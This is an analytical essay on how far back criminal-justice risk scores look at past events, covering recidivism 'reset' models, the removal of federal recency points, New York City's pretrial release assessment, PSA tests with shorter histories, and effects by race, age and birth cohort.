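Criminal justice tools usually estimate a person's risk at conviction or release, but an employer may see the record fifteen years later. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) proposes a *reset principle*, which requires a model to estimate the person's risk as of the background check.

The calculation uses a survival function, S(t), which is the share of people who still have no new conviction after t years. For someone who has already been clean for t years, the chance of a new conviction in the next u years is

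1 − S(t + u)/S(t).

In the rough Essex model, which uses arrests instead of convictions, the chance of a new arrest within five years is 56% at the start. For a person who has gone ten years without a new arrest, the chance over the next five is 7%. An employer who relied on the original estimate would overstate that person's risk eightfold.

The RAND team built a model of this kind from North Carolina conviction data on more than one million people. They used machine learning to account for detailed criminal histories, and report that the predicted risks matched the observed rates well. They recommend using at least ten years of conviction records and testing any such model on people whose data were not used to build it.

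Bushway and colleagues also found that most people with a conviction never get another. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics reports that most people released from prison in a given year are convicted again, but a sample of one year's releases overrepresents frequent offenders. Suppose that over twenty years, 90 people each have one conviction and 10 people each have ten. Only 10% of the people reoffend, but they account for 100 of the 190 convictions, so about half of those convicted in a single year will be repeat offenders. Bushway and colleagues want policymakers to base rules for everyone with a record on the share of all convicted people who reoffend.

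In North Carolina, even the people with the highest initial risk eventually came to resemble those with the lowest. The Dutch finding that some people never "redeem" themselves doesn't contradict this, because it comes from comparing people with convictions to people without any. The low-risk group in North Carolina also had convictions.

Resetting a person's risk estimate after a long clean period works whether individuals become less risky or the riskier ones reoffend early and drop out of the clean group. An employer needs to know the risk of an applicant who has stayed clean for ten years, but not which process made it low. The cause matters more for a court deciding how to weigh the dates of several old events.

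### Years without a new sexual offence

Many laws treat people convicted of sexual offences as a lasting danger. Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Reductions in risk based on time offense free in the community*. They modelled the risk of a new sexual offence over 25 years in a combined sample of more than 7,000 people. The risk fell the longer people went without a new sexual offence, in every age group and at every initial level of risk. A new non-sexual offence raised the risk of a sexual one, so a tool that used only the years since the last sexual offence would miss this increase.

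The risk of reoffending falls most over time for people who start at high risk. In a pooled sample of 7,740 people, 22% of the high-risk group committed a new recorded sexual offence within five years of release. Among those who had gone ten years without one, 4.2% did so in the next five. The low-risk group's five-year rate stayed between 1% and 5% throughout.

In an expert report for a court case, Hanson (2023) compares these risks with the chance that a man in the general population commits a sexual offence "out of the blue". The lowest-risk people with a past sexual offence are below this baseline from the outset, so their redemption time is zero. After ten years in the community without a new sexual offence, most people with such a history are no riskier than men in general.

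These results don't separate change from sorting either, because even people scored as high-risk offend at very different rates. Many victims also never report sexual offences, so some people who appear offence-free are not. Underreporting also affects the figures for men in the general population, so the comparison with them is somewhat more reliable than the absolute rates.

At least one widely used tool now accounts for the time a person has spent offence-free since release. The *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) includes a new section on how to adjust for it. Evaluators can therefore use the same scale to reach a lower estimate for someone who has been out for ten years without offending than for someone leaving prison today.

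### The federal recency points

The US federal sentencing guidelines once added 2 recency points if a person committed the new offence less than two years after release from a sentence of at least 60 days, or while in prison or on the run. Another rule added 2 points, which lawyers call *status points*, for offending while on probation, on parole or under another criminal sentence. A person who qualified for both got only 1 recency point, so the two rules together added at most 3 points.

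For example, suppose someone left prison after a three-year sentence and committed a new federal crime eighteen months later, while still under supervision. The old sentence added 3 points, the supervision 2 and the recent release 1, for a total of 6. Without the recency point, the total would be 5, still in the same criminal-history category, so the sentencing range would not change.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Computation of Recency Criminal History Points under USSG §4A1.1(e)* (2010) reports that 14,548 people received recency points in fiscal year 2009. About two-thirds of them also received status points, and the recency points changed the criminal history category in only 30% of cases.

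To test whether the recency points improved prediction, the Commission used records of US citizens to compare people who reoffended with people who didn't, checking which person in each pair had the higher score. The AUC is based on the same idea. In 3,018 comparisons, the other criminal-history items alone failed to give the reoffender the higher score. Adding the recency points corrected ten of these (0.3%). That figure leaves out any comparisons the recency points made worse, so the net benefit may have been even smaller.

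The effect on sentences was much larger. The Commission estimated that without the points, 4,189 of the people sentenced in 2009 would have moved down a category, and their average sentence would have fallen from 49 months to 41.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 742* removed the recency points, effective 1 November 2010. Weak prediction was one of several reasons. Judges often gave sentences below the recommended range in cases with recency points, and some offence guidelines already took criminal history into account. Witnesses also told the Commission that a quick return to crime may reflect how hard it is to rebuild a life after prison rather than greater culpability. This last argument is about how much punishment people deserve, so it would apply even if the points had predicted well.

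The change was not retroactive, so people already in prison did not benefit. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Analysis of the Impact of Amendment to Section 4A1.1* (2010) found that judges had sentenced 164,704 people with recency points between 1991 and 2009, and that 7,977 of those still in prison could have sought a shorter sentence if it had been. A week after the Commission voted to drop the points, the defendant in *United States v. Adam* was sentenced to 110 months. Without the points, the recommended range would have started at 100 months instead of 110, but the First Circuit upheld the sentence in 2011.

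The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 821* later cut the 2 status points to the single point in today's guidelines.

### Why recency can predict and still add little

An item can be strongly related to reoffending and still add nothing to a score that already contains the same information. In this invented example, people whose latest event is recent reoffend almost twice as often as those whose latest event is old.

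| | Latest event recent | Latest event old |
|---|---|---|
| Many past events | 400 people, 60% reoffend | 100 people, 60% reoffend |
| Few past events | 100 people, 20% reoffend | 400 people, 20% reoffend |
| Everyone | 52% reoffend | 28% reoffend |

Recency has no predictive value among people with many events or among people with few. It predicts risk overall only because people with many events are more likely to have a recent one.

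In real records, the number of events overlaps with recency because people with more events tend to have a more recent last one. If *n* events fall at random over *T* years, the latest is on average *T*/(*n* + 1) years old. Over ten years, that is five years for a person with one event and two years for a person with four. Age also overlaps with recency, since a 20-year-old can't have an adult conviction more than about two years old.

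Age also roughly determines a person's time at risk, apart from any years in prison. If rates are constant, clean time adds almost nothing to a score that combines the count and age correctly. Recency therefore improves the score only to the extent that people's rates change or the score combines the count and age badly.

The federal criminal-history score doesn't include age, so the overlap there came mainly from other items. Someone who left prison less than two years ago necessarily has points for a prison sentence and is often still under supervision, which added status points. Before adding recency points, the guidelines also excluded most sentences more than ten or fifteen years old. The Commission's result is therefore little evidence of whether a thirty-year-old conviction should count as much as a new one.

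Clean time also varies less among people being sentenced than among people undergoing background checks. Everyone a judge sentences has just committed an offence, so the recency points could only distinguish people by how soon after prison they did it. Job applicants may have gone one year or thirty without a conviction. RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024), a guide based on this research, calls the time since the last conviction the most reliable factor in predicting future behaviour, ahead of age and the number of convictions. This is compatible with the Commission's finding, because the best single predictor among job applicants can still add almost nothing to a sentencing score that already includes several related items.

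## What happens to a pretrial score when it looks back less far?

New York City replaced a pretrial score that counted warrants for life with one that ignores them after five years, and the new score predicts missed court dates slightly better. A study of the PSA found that using shorter criminal histories didn't make its predictions of new arrests worse. Both changes moved people out of the high-risk group. In New York, though, this was mostly because the designers moved the cut-offs, which probably also explains much of the smaller gap between black and white defendants.

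### Two thousand candidate items

The city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a nonprofit, interviews people whom police are holding before their first court appearance. It scores their chances of returning to court and advises the judge on whether to release them without bail or supervision. Siddiqi (2004), in *CJA's New Release-Recommendation System*, explains that the advice depended only on community ties until the 2003 version added other criteria, including whether a person had ever had a warrant.

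CJA switched to a new version of its release assessment in November 2019. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, 2020) describes how two research teams developed it using data on about a million arrests between 2009 and 2015. The teams wanted to predict whether a released person would miss a required hearing and have a warrant issued as a result.

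For several months the teams worked separately, one with traditional social-science methods and the other with data science. Each built many versions of the same facts. For example, prior convictions could be a yes-or-no item, a count, or the time since the latest one. The yes-or-no items and counts could cover all crimes, only felonies or only thefts, over the past year, the past three years, or the period from three to five years ago. This produced about 2,000 candidate items.

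The teams tested how strongly each item was related to missing court, then combined the strongest in statistical models until each team had eight to ten left. Both the number of past events and their recency stood out. Together, the teams then fitted a logistic regression, a model that gives each item a weight, and rounded the weights to whole points. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses points for each item, so a high score means lower risk, unlike on the PSA.

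| Item | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Latest warrant | Past year: 6; one to two years ago: 4; two to five years ago: 3 |
| Two or more warrants in the past five years | 2 |
| Any conviction in the past year | 2 |
| Misdemeanour convictions in the past three years | One: 1; two: 2; three or more: 3 |
| Any felony conviction in the past ten years | 1 |
| Pending case | 3 |
| Time at last two addresses | No address: 5; under three years: 2 |
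| Not reachable by phone | 3 |

In the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment*, the current scoring card, every item about past warrants and convictions stops counting after a set time. A misdemeanour conviction lowers the score by 3 points in its first year, by 1 point for the next two years and not at all after that. A felony conviction also lowers it by 3 points at first, then by 1 point until the conviction is ten years old. Even a pending case counts only if the arrest was in the past five years. Several warrants from the same day count as one, whereas the PSA counts missed hearings by case.

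Early and Late scored the same on the 2003 warrant item. If each of their missed dates led to a warrant and they lose no points for anything else, Early now has a perfect 25 and Late has 17. Late would need four and a half years without another warrant to reach 25, but on the PSA neither can ever get back to the best score.

### One warrant as it ages

The next table follows a person with a single warrant and no other deductions. CJA gives judges the appearance rates, which show how many of every 100 people with similar scores attended all their hearings. The miss rates are based on 57,695 cases from 2014 in which the court released the person.

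| Age of latest warrant | Miss rate in 2014, all people in this group | Points lost for one warrant | Score | Appearance rate, original card | Appearance rate, 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 30.5% | 6 | 19 | 82 | 83 |
| One to two years | 23.9% | 4 | 21 | 87 | 89 |
| Two to five years | 18.3% | 3 | 22 | 87 | 89 |
| Over five years | 13.9% | 0 | 25 | 93 | 96 |
| No warrant ever | 8.9% | 0 | 25 | 93 | 96 |

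The appearance rate shown to a judge doesn't change when the warrant becomes two years old, because scores of 21 and 22 are in the same band. One warrant on its own never prevents a release recommendation either, since even people charged with a violent felony get one at 19 points. But the warrant's age can change the recommendation in combination with other items. Suppose someone charged with a nonviolent felony has a pending case and no phone, which leaves 19 points before counting any warrants. With a warrant from 23 months ago, the score is 15 and the advice is to consider all options. Two months later, the score is 16 and the advice is to release.

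The 13.9% in the table is calculated from two published breakdowns. Of the 19,864 people with any prior warrant, 11,102 had one in the past five years. If both breakdowns count the same warrants, the other 8,762 had only older ones, and 1,216 of them (13.9%) missed court. The 2003 item therefore grouped people with a 14% risk with people with a 31% risk. The new item separates them, but groups the 14% group with people who have never had a warrant, whose risk is 9%.

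The number of warrants, not their age, explains part of the pattern in the table. Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York report a miss rate of 11.3% for people with no warrants in the past five years, 23.2% for people with one and 27.6% for people with two. The rate rises much more with the first warrant than with the second, which is why the designers used categories instead of a plain count.

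The regression weights give a rough idea of how much recency matters once the number of warrants is taken into account. Having the latest warrant in the past year instead of two to five years ago raises the odds of missing court by about 41%, while having a second warrant raises them by about 20%. This is some evidence that warrant dates carry information, but settling the question would take a matched comparison, because the model treats two warrants the same as ten and doesn't include how many court dates each person had.

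### How much did the dates improve accuracy?

Luminosity and the Crime Lab measured the strength of each item with phi, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Phi was 0.161 for the old warrant item, 0.195 for the time since the latest warrant, and 0.154 for having two or more warrants in five years. Based on the published counts, a yes-or-no item for any warrant in the past five years would have had a phi of 0.182. About three-fifths of the gain from 0.161 to 0.195 therefore came from ignoring older warrants, and the rest from distinguishing between the newer ones.

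The new item, time since the latest warrant, does less well on AUC than on phi. Used alone, it has an AUC of 0.612, compared with 0.614 for the old item. An item can have a high phi by picking out a small group with a very high risk, but ties hold down the AUC, and the new item leaves 81% of people tied with no warrant in the past five years. A separate category for warrants more than five years old would raise its AUC to about 0.634. The gain might be smaller in a full score, where other items overlap with this one, but it suggests that the designers gave up some accuracy by letting old warrants drop to zero instead of keeping a small deduction, as the PSA does for older missed dates.

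The AUC of the whole score rose from 0.670 to 0.677. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one person who missed court and one who didn't, the new version ranks about seven more correctly. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it can't all be attributed to the time limits, because the designers made other changes too. They dropped the items for having a job, reporting a New York address and expecting someone at the first hearing, and added one for time at the last two addresses. They also fitted the new points to cases from 2009 to 2013, while the old points came from research in the early 2000s. Refitting the old items to newer data might have raised the AUC by itself.

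The new version also distinguishes poorly among low-risk people. It would have given the top score of 25 to two-fifths of the people released in 2014, and 6.6% of that group missed court. The 2003 version gave the top score to only 4% of people, of whom 4.8% missed court. The new version is better, however, at identifying people with a very high risk.

### The gap between black and white defendants

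On the 2014 data, the share of black defendants with a release recommendation rises from 31.7% under the 2003 version to 86.6% under the new one. For white defendants, it rises from 41.1% to 90.9%. The gap falls from 9.4 percentage points to 4.3, which might suggest that no longer counting old warrants made the score fairer.

But the overall share of defendants recommended for release also rose, from 34.8% to 88.4%, and there is less room for a large gap when almost everyone gets the same recommendation. One way to allow for this is to compare odds instead of percentages. By that measure, the disparity didn't shrink. A white defendant's odds of a release recommendation were 1.50 times a black defendant's under the 2003 version and 1.55 times under the new one.

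The extra release recommendations came mainly from the cut-offs. The 2003 version put 46% of people in the "not recommended" group, although courts eventually released 84% of all defendants before their cases ended. The designers of the new version wanted to recommend release for as many people as possible without raising the projected number of missed court dates above the city's existing level. They therefore set the cut-offs at 12 points for misdemeanours, 16 for nonviolent felonies and 19 for violent ones.

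The false positive rate, here the share of people with perfect attendance at hearings who were in the "not recommended" group, fell from 36.9% to 3.1%. The published score distributions allow a comparison with similar cut-offs, because about a tenth of released defendants scored −6 or lower on the 2003 version and about a tenth would have scored 15 or lower on the new one.

| | Lowest tenth, 2003 version | Lowest tenth, new version |
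|---|---|---|
| Share of all released defendants | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Share of people who attended every hearing | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Share of people who missed court | 22% | 25% |

Flagging the lowest tenth would have produced the same false positive rate under either version. The new items would have identified a few more of the people who later missed court, but the twelvefold drop in false positives was due to the cut-offs.

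There is some evidence that the new version also narrowed the racial gap in a way that cut-offs alone don't explain. Among people who attended every hearing, black defendants were 1.58 times as likely as white defendants to be in the "not recommended" group under the 2003 version (42.0% against 26.6%), and 1.33 times as likely under the new version (3.6% against 2.7%). Raising the cut-off for that group wouldn't normally reduce this ratio. However, either of two other differences between the versions could have changed it. The 2003 version also put some people in the group for reasons unrelated to their score, such as an active warrant. The new version has a middle category, "consider all options", which is only for people charged with felonies and doesn't count as a false positive.

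The appearance rates were fairly well calibrated by race. Among people with 25 points, for example, the estimated rate was 92.1% for black defendants and 94.6% for white defendants. The score was less accurate for women at the lower end. At 9 to 11 points, the estimated rate was 54% for women and 65% for men, so a judge who relied on the combined figure of 63% would overestimate women's chance of appearing.

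After the designers had finished the model, New York required the expungement of cases in which the only convictions were for two marijuana offences. This allowed a small test of removing one kind of record completely. Without those cases, less than 1% of recommendations changed, always in the defendant's favour.

### The same points in later years

The gap disappeared once the new version was in use. Peterson (2020), *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, covers 25,300 cases from its first four months. In these cases, 83.9% of black defendants, 83.5% of white defendants and 85.8% of Hispanic defendants were recommended for release. White defendants were the most likely to be in the "not recommended" group, and black defendants were the most likely to be in the middle category.

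From 2021 to 2023, white defendants were slightly less likely than black or Hispanic defendants to get a release recommendation. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 cases from those years and found rates of 87% for black defendants, 88% for Hispanic defendants and 85% for white defendants. They count black Hispanic people as Hispanic, whereas CJA counts them as black. The 2014 projection put the rate for white defendants 4.3 points above the rate for black defendants, so the gap had moved by about six points while the scoring rule stayed the same.

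The people going through the courts must have changed in some way. One possible cause is the state's bail reform, which took effect in January 2020 and directed police to release more people with a ticket to appear in court later. CJA doesn't interview those people, so they have no score. A racial gap depends on who is in the data as well as on the look-back rule, so when we compare the gap before and after a new rule, we can mistake a change in who is in the data for an effect of the rule.

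Accuracy also changed far more between years than between versions. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025), in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, retested the score on cases from 2022 and 2023. Goh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.796, up from 0.677 on the 2014 cases. That increase is seventeen times the score's improvement over the 2003 version. The retest shows that the score as a whole still works, but not how much the dates contribute. In the retest, the score recommended release for 85% of black, 86% of Hispanic and 81% of white defendants.

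In March 2026 CJA updated the appearance rates on the card but left the points and cut-offs alone. The rate for a perfect 25 rose from 93% to 96%, while the rate for scores of 0 to 3 fell from 42% to 30%. The relative risk shown for a warrant in the past year also rose. On the original card, a person whose only deduction was for such a warrant had an 18% chance of missing court, about two and a half times the 7% for someone with no deductions. On the 2026 card the figures are 17% and 4%, a ratio of more than four. Some of the change may be due to method, since the original rates included estimates for people whom judges had kept in jail.

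### What judges do with the record

Judges can still consider the rest of a person's record when the score uses a shorter look-back period. From 2021 to 2023, when the score led to a release recommendation, judges granted unconditional release to 83% of people charged with misdemeanours, 51% of those charged with nonviolent felonies and 30% of those charged with violent felonies. They were less likely to follow the recommendation if the person had warrants, convictions or a pending case.

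Because the score already includes these factors, Goh and colleagues conclude that judges overrate them. That seems too strong, because a release recommendation covers a wide range of scores. Someone with 19 points is about four times as likely to miss court as someone with 25. In violent felony cases, judges released 39% of people with 25 points and 17% of those with 19 to 22. The judges may have been reacting to real differences in risk that the recommendation doesn't show.

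Still, 39% is low for people who almost always come back to court. A perfect score requires no warrant in five years and no felony conviction in ten, but people with perfect scores can have older ones, and judges may have held those against them. Goh and colleagues can't test this, because their data on criminal history include only the items in the score. The current charge probably matters more. Judges followed recommendations to release in 48% of violent felony cases involving assault but only 11% of those involving weapons. Many judges may also never have looked at the score.

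Judges' decisions brought back a racial gap that the recommendations no longer had. In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges released 26% of black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. After Goh and colleagues accounted for factors such as the charge, criminal history and housing, the gap between black and white defendants fell from 17 points to 9. So roughly half of the gap was linked to those factors, which included recent warrants and convictions that the score had already counted.

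### The PSA with one to ten years of history

New York changed almost everything else along with its time limits, but DeMichele, Inkpen and colleagues (2024) tested the limits more directly in *How long is long enough*. Using jail admissions from a large jurisdiction in the southeastern United States, they recalculated the PSA's new-arrest scale with criminal histories of different lengths, from one year to ten. They compared the scores and their predictive validity by race. Shorter histories could reduce the share of people scored as high risk with no loss in validity, and the researchers suggest that using them might be a practical way to reduce disparities between groups.

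The fall in the high-risk share is partly due to how the scale works. A past conviction, jail sentence or missed court date can only add points, so leaving some out can never raise anyone's score. With a ten-year limit, for example, the 55-year-old who went to prison for a violent felony at 25 would drop from a score of 3 to 1.

Prediction didn't get worse with the shorter history, which is the more informative result. This is plausible even if old convictions do predict new arrests. Many people with an old conviction also have a recent one, which still earns them the points. The PSA's felony item is an ever item, so a person with felonies from two and twelve years ago gets the same point with a five-year history as with a lifetime one. The scale also includes age and pending charges, which don't depend on how far back the court looks.

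A score that uses a shorter history can rank people equally well and still need new cut-offs. Suppose 200 people have a score of 3 and a quarter of them are rearrested. A shorter history then moves 50 people down from a score of 4, and 35% of those 50 are rearrested. The rearrest rate for a score of 3 rises from 25% to 27%. If the county still releases everyone with a score of 3 and detains people with a 4, it will release 50 more people, and there will be 17 or 18 more rearrests. That may be a good trade, but the county could have made a similar one by moving its cut-off. A smaller high-risk group is therefore not enough to show that a shorter history is better.

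Both cases suggest that a pretrial score can stay accurate without most old events. DeMichele and colleagues provide the stronger evidence because they changed only the length of the history. New York shows that a score with time limits on every past warrant and conviction can work in a large court system for years. Neither case shows that old events are uninformative, and New York's figures suggest that they are informative, because people with only old warrants missed court about one and a half times as often as people who had never had a warrant.

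The evidence on fairness is weaker, because in both cases the look-back period changed together with the share of people labelled high risk. A better test would compare short and long histories while holding that share constant. Researchers could run it on the New York records, which Hwang deposited in a restricted archive (*CJA Release Assessment*, 2023). They could extend the five-year limit on warrants to ten years or a lifetime, refit the points, and adjust the cut-offs so that 88% of people still get a release recommendation. Any remaining change in the gap between black and white defendants would then come from the look-back period.

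## Which groups gain and which lose when old events stop counting?

Older people gain the most when a score stops counting old events, because more of their record is old. Young people gain almost nothing. Gaps between racial groups can narrow or widen, even if one group has longer records only because police record more of what its members do. Which happens depends on how far back the score looks, how many events it takes to be flagged and how you measure the gap.

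Dropping old events from a score like the PSA can't raise anyone's total. People therefore lose only if the designers then lower the cut-off to keep flagging the same share of defendants, or give recent events more points when they refit the score. Someone like Late, whose missed court dates are all recent, could then replace Early in the high-risk group.

### Two groups that behave alike

Suppose two groups behave identically, but police record 0.1 events per person per year in one and 0.2 in the other. At a constant recorded rate of λ, the chance that a person has at least one event on record from the past T years is 1 − e^(−λT).

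| Look-back period | Lightly policed group with any event | Heavily policed group with any event | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of shares | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 33% | 15 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 63% | 86% | 23 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 30 years | 95% | Nearly 100% | 5 | 1.05 | 21 |

The gap is widest at about seven years, when 50% of the lightly policed group and 75% of the heavily policed group have an event. By thirty years it has almost closed, because nearly everyone in both groups has one. If a court cut a thirty-year look-back to ten, it would clear 32 of every 100 people in the lightly policed group but only 13 in the heavily policed one. The gap would grow from 5 percentage points to 23. Cutting the look-back again to two years would clear another 45 in the lightly policed group and 53 in the heavily policed one, and the gap would shrink to 15 points.

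With these rates, the ratio of shares is 1 + e^(−0.1T), which falls as the period gets longer, and the ratio of odds is 1 + e^(0.1T), which rises. A longer period therefore looks fairer by the first measure and less fair by the second. Someone defending a lifetime item can cite the ratio of shares, while someone attacking it can cite the ratio of odds from the same data.

The effect of shortening the look-back period also depends on the cut-off. If the court flags only people with three or more events, it flags 58% of one group and 94% of the other with a thirty-year period, and 8% and 32% with a ten-year one. The shorter period therefore narrows the gap from 36 percentage points to 24, whereas it widened the gap when the item needed only one event.

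Everyone in this example behaves alike, so the flag is unrelated to what a person will do, and each group's false positive rate equals the share of the group flagged. But a researcher who measured the outcome by new recorded events might not notice this. In the next year, 10% of the lightly policed group and 18% of the heavily policed group will have a new recorded event. If the groups are the same size, 14% of people with an event in the past ten years will have a new one, compared with 12% of everyone else. The item therefore seems predictive, and the researcher can see that it isn't only by comparing people within each group, where those with and without a record have the same risk.

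### Race

Real groups can differ in behaviour as well as in policing, and their records reflect both. In *Criminal Conviction Records in New York City (1980-2019)*, Cadoff, Bond and colleagues (2021) report that 745,924 people received a criminal conviction in the city over that period, of whom 42% are black and 37% Hispanic. Black people received 54% of the convictions and Hispanic people 33%, counting only from 1990 because earlier data on race are unreliable. Black people with a record therefore seem to have more convictions each than others with a record, so a lifetime count would separate the groups more than an item that records only whether someone has ever been convicted.

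Police priorities account for some of these convictions. Arrests in the city rose from about 151,000 in 1980 to 339,000 in 2010, mostly because misdemeanour arrests increased. A third of all convictions over the four decades were for selling or possessing drugs. A lifetime count keeps the effects of those priorities in the score long after the police have changed them.

Racial differences in criminal records carry over into risk scores. Spohn (2023), in *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?*, studied defendants released before trial in four Arizona counties and found that race or ethnicity affected the PSA's failure-to-appear score and most of the items in the assessment. Racial differences in records also carry over into sentences, since a longer record makes prison more likely and prison terms longer. A judge who treats equal records equally will still give longer sentences,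 on average, to the group with longer records.

Defenders of these scores reply that criminal history also predicts outcomes. In Spohn's data, people with higher FTA scores were more likely to miss court. Silver, DeMichele and colleagues, in *Justice involvement prediction as individuals age*, describe a large body of research finding that people with the same score have about the same chance of the outcome, whatever their race. They also accept that over-enforcement can raise some groups' scores. Both can be true because scores can be equally accurate for two groups and still be higher for one of them.

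If a record predicts future arrests within each racial group, it can't be merely a stand-in for race, as it was in the example above. This is a good reply to the strongest version of the criticism, but the prediction could still reflect uneven enforcement. Among people of the same race, some live in more heavily policed neighbourhoods, and they will tend to have both more past arrests and more future ones.

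This problem affects missed court dates less, because the court records them whatever neighbourhood the person comes from. But people whom police arrest more often have more court dates to miss. Suppose two people each have a 10% chance of missing any given hearing, and one has had five hearings while the other has had twenty. The chance of at least one miss is 41% for the first person and 88% for the second. Counting only the latest fifth of each person's hearings would change those figures to 10% and 34%, which narrows the gap but increases the ratio. Dividing misses by hearings would give both people 10% on average.

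A short window can also hurt people in places where policing has recently become heavier. Suppose that for eighteen years police recorded 0.2 events a year per person in Eastside and 0.1 in Westside. Then, two years ago, they reduced policing in Eastside, where the rate fell to 0.05, and began a crackdown in Westside, where it rose to 0.5. Over the twenty years, people in Eastside have an average of 3.7 events and people in Westside 2.8. But in the last two years, 10% of people in Eastside have at least one event, compared with 63% in Westside. Switching from a lifetime count to a two-year window would therefore give Westside the higher average score instead of Eastside, even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

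So there is no general answer to whether a shorter look-back narrows racial gaps. New York's new score and the recalculated PSA don't provide one, because in both cases the share of people labelled high risk changed at the same time.

Criminal history can also mislead when groups with similar records have different risks. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, a trade-magazine article, cites research finding that scores based mainly on criminal history overstate women's risk, especially of violent crime. Counting only recent events wouldn't necessarily help, since a man and a woman with the same recent record would still get the same points. The direction of the error also depends on the outcome being predicted. In New York, women with low scores were more likely to miss court than men with the same scores.

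### Age

Suppose police record an average of 0.2 events a year for each person between 18 and 30, and 0.05 a year after that. By 20, a third of people have an event on record, and by 50, 97% do. But the chance of a new event in the next year is 18% at 20 and only 5% at 50, so an item that counts events from any time in the past wrongly ranks 50-year-olds as the riskier group. An item that counts only the last five years ranks the two ages correctly, flagging 33% of 20-year-olds and 22% of 50-year-olds.

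The window does not lower the 20-year-olds' scores, because their adult records are at most two years old. If the court lowered its cut-off to keep the number of flagged people constant, the 20-year-olds would make up a larger share of the high-risk group. That might be accurate, since they are at higher risk in this example, but they would still be worse off.

Many people could gain. Cadoff and colleagues found that 69% of New Yorkers with a conviction were over 45 and 64% had gone at least ten years without a new one. A ten-year limit would clear the records of about 477,000 people, presumably most of them middle-aged or older.

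Silver and colleagues tested how the PSA performs at different ages, using 31,527 people aged 18 to 68 whom three counties had booked into jail in 2017 or 2018 and released before trial. The average new-arrest score was high up to the early twenties, when people get points for being young. It then rose steadily from age 24 to 50. The average violence score was highest at 65 to 68, although new violent arrests became less common with age. We would expect this pattern if convictions accumulate while risk falls, but only 6% of the sample was 56 or older, so the averages for the oldest people may not be reliable.

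Silver and colleagues expected the PSA to overestimate older people's risk and underestimate younger people's, a pattern Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp had found in 2017 with a tool for people already convicted. They found only limited evidence of it. An extra point on the score raised the odds of the outcome by about the same proportion at every age, and the small differences between ages weren't statistically significant.

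A score can pass that test and still overestimate older people's risk. For example, each extra point might double the odds of an arrest at every age, while older people have half the odds of younger people with the same score.

Their other results suggest that something like this is happening. Among people with the same score, each extra year of age lowered the odds of missing court by 0.5%, of a new arrest by 1.5% and of a new violent arrest by 1.7%, after adjusting for the current charge, length of follow-up, race, sex and county. The table shows how large these reductions become over a thirty-year age difference.

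| Outcome | Odds for a 50-year-old compared with a 20-year-old with the same score |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | 14% lower |
| New arrest | 36% lower |
| New violent arrest | 40% lower |

The difference is smallest on the scale for missed court dates, which relies most on a two-year window, and larger on the two scales that rely more on lifetime convictions. The different time windows may partly explain this, but arrests may also fall faster with age than missed court dates do.

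The PSA ranked risk slightly more accurately among older people than among younger ones. From age 18 to 68, the AUC rose from about 0.62 to 0.65 for missed court dates, from 0.63 to 0.68 for new arrests and from 0.62 to 0.67 for violent arrests. This is consistent with fixed propensities, because a clean record is much better evidence of low risk after 42 years as an adult than after one. Lifetime items may therefore help to rank older people while making their scores too high. Counting only events in a short recent window would lower the scores but make the ranking less accurate. Dividing the count by the person's years at risk could lower the scores and keep the ranking accurate.

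Silver and colleagues compared people of different ages at about the same time, rather than following the same people as they aged. The 60-year-olds in their data were born four decades before the 20-year-olds and grew up under different policing, so the study can't separate the effect of getting older from the effect of when a person was born.

### Birth cohort

To separate them, researchers need to compare people at the same age in different years. The sociologist Robert Sampson and colleagues could do this because they had followed more than 1,000 Chicago children born at different times. *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (Sampson, 2026) reports that children born in the mid-1990s had been arrested by age 20 at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s.

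Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested what this does to a risk score. They used data on 1,057 people from the Chicago study and built models to predict whether police would arrest someone between ages 17 and 24. One model used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another started from 35 features, including these six. They fitted both models to people born between 1979 and 1988, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s.

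| Model | AUC, older cohort | AUC, younger cohort | Overestimate of the younger cohort's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six risk factors | 0.726 | 0.669 | 89% |
| 35 features | 0.730 | 0.712 | 56% |

The models were well calibrated for the older cohort. For the younger one, a group with a predicted risk of 40% on the six-factor model would have had an actual arrest rate of about 21%. That model's predictions were between 1.7 and 2.2 times the observed rates in all three racial groups the researchers examined. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), an earlier study of the same cohorts, also found no significant evidence that the cohort difference varied by race or gender. It left open whether a person's criminal record could correct the error.

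When Montana and colleagues added arrests at age 17 or 18 to their models and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the overestimates fell to about 67% and 35%. These are still large errors for models that include a recent event.

People's risk rankings also changed. Montana and colleagues ranked the younger cohort twice, once with a model fitted to the older cohort and once with a model fitted to the younger cohort. On average, only 53% of the people in the top quarter of one ranking were also in the top quarter of the other, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

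Lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same proportion wouldn't be enough, because some predictors changed more than others between the cohorts. Having a single caregiver was a weak predictor of arrest in the older cohort but a strong one in the younger. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver predicted fewer arrests in the older cohort and more in the younger. The effects of being male and of low self-control hardly changed.

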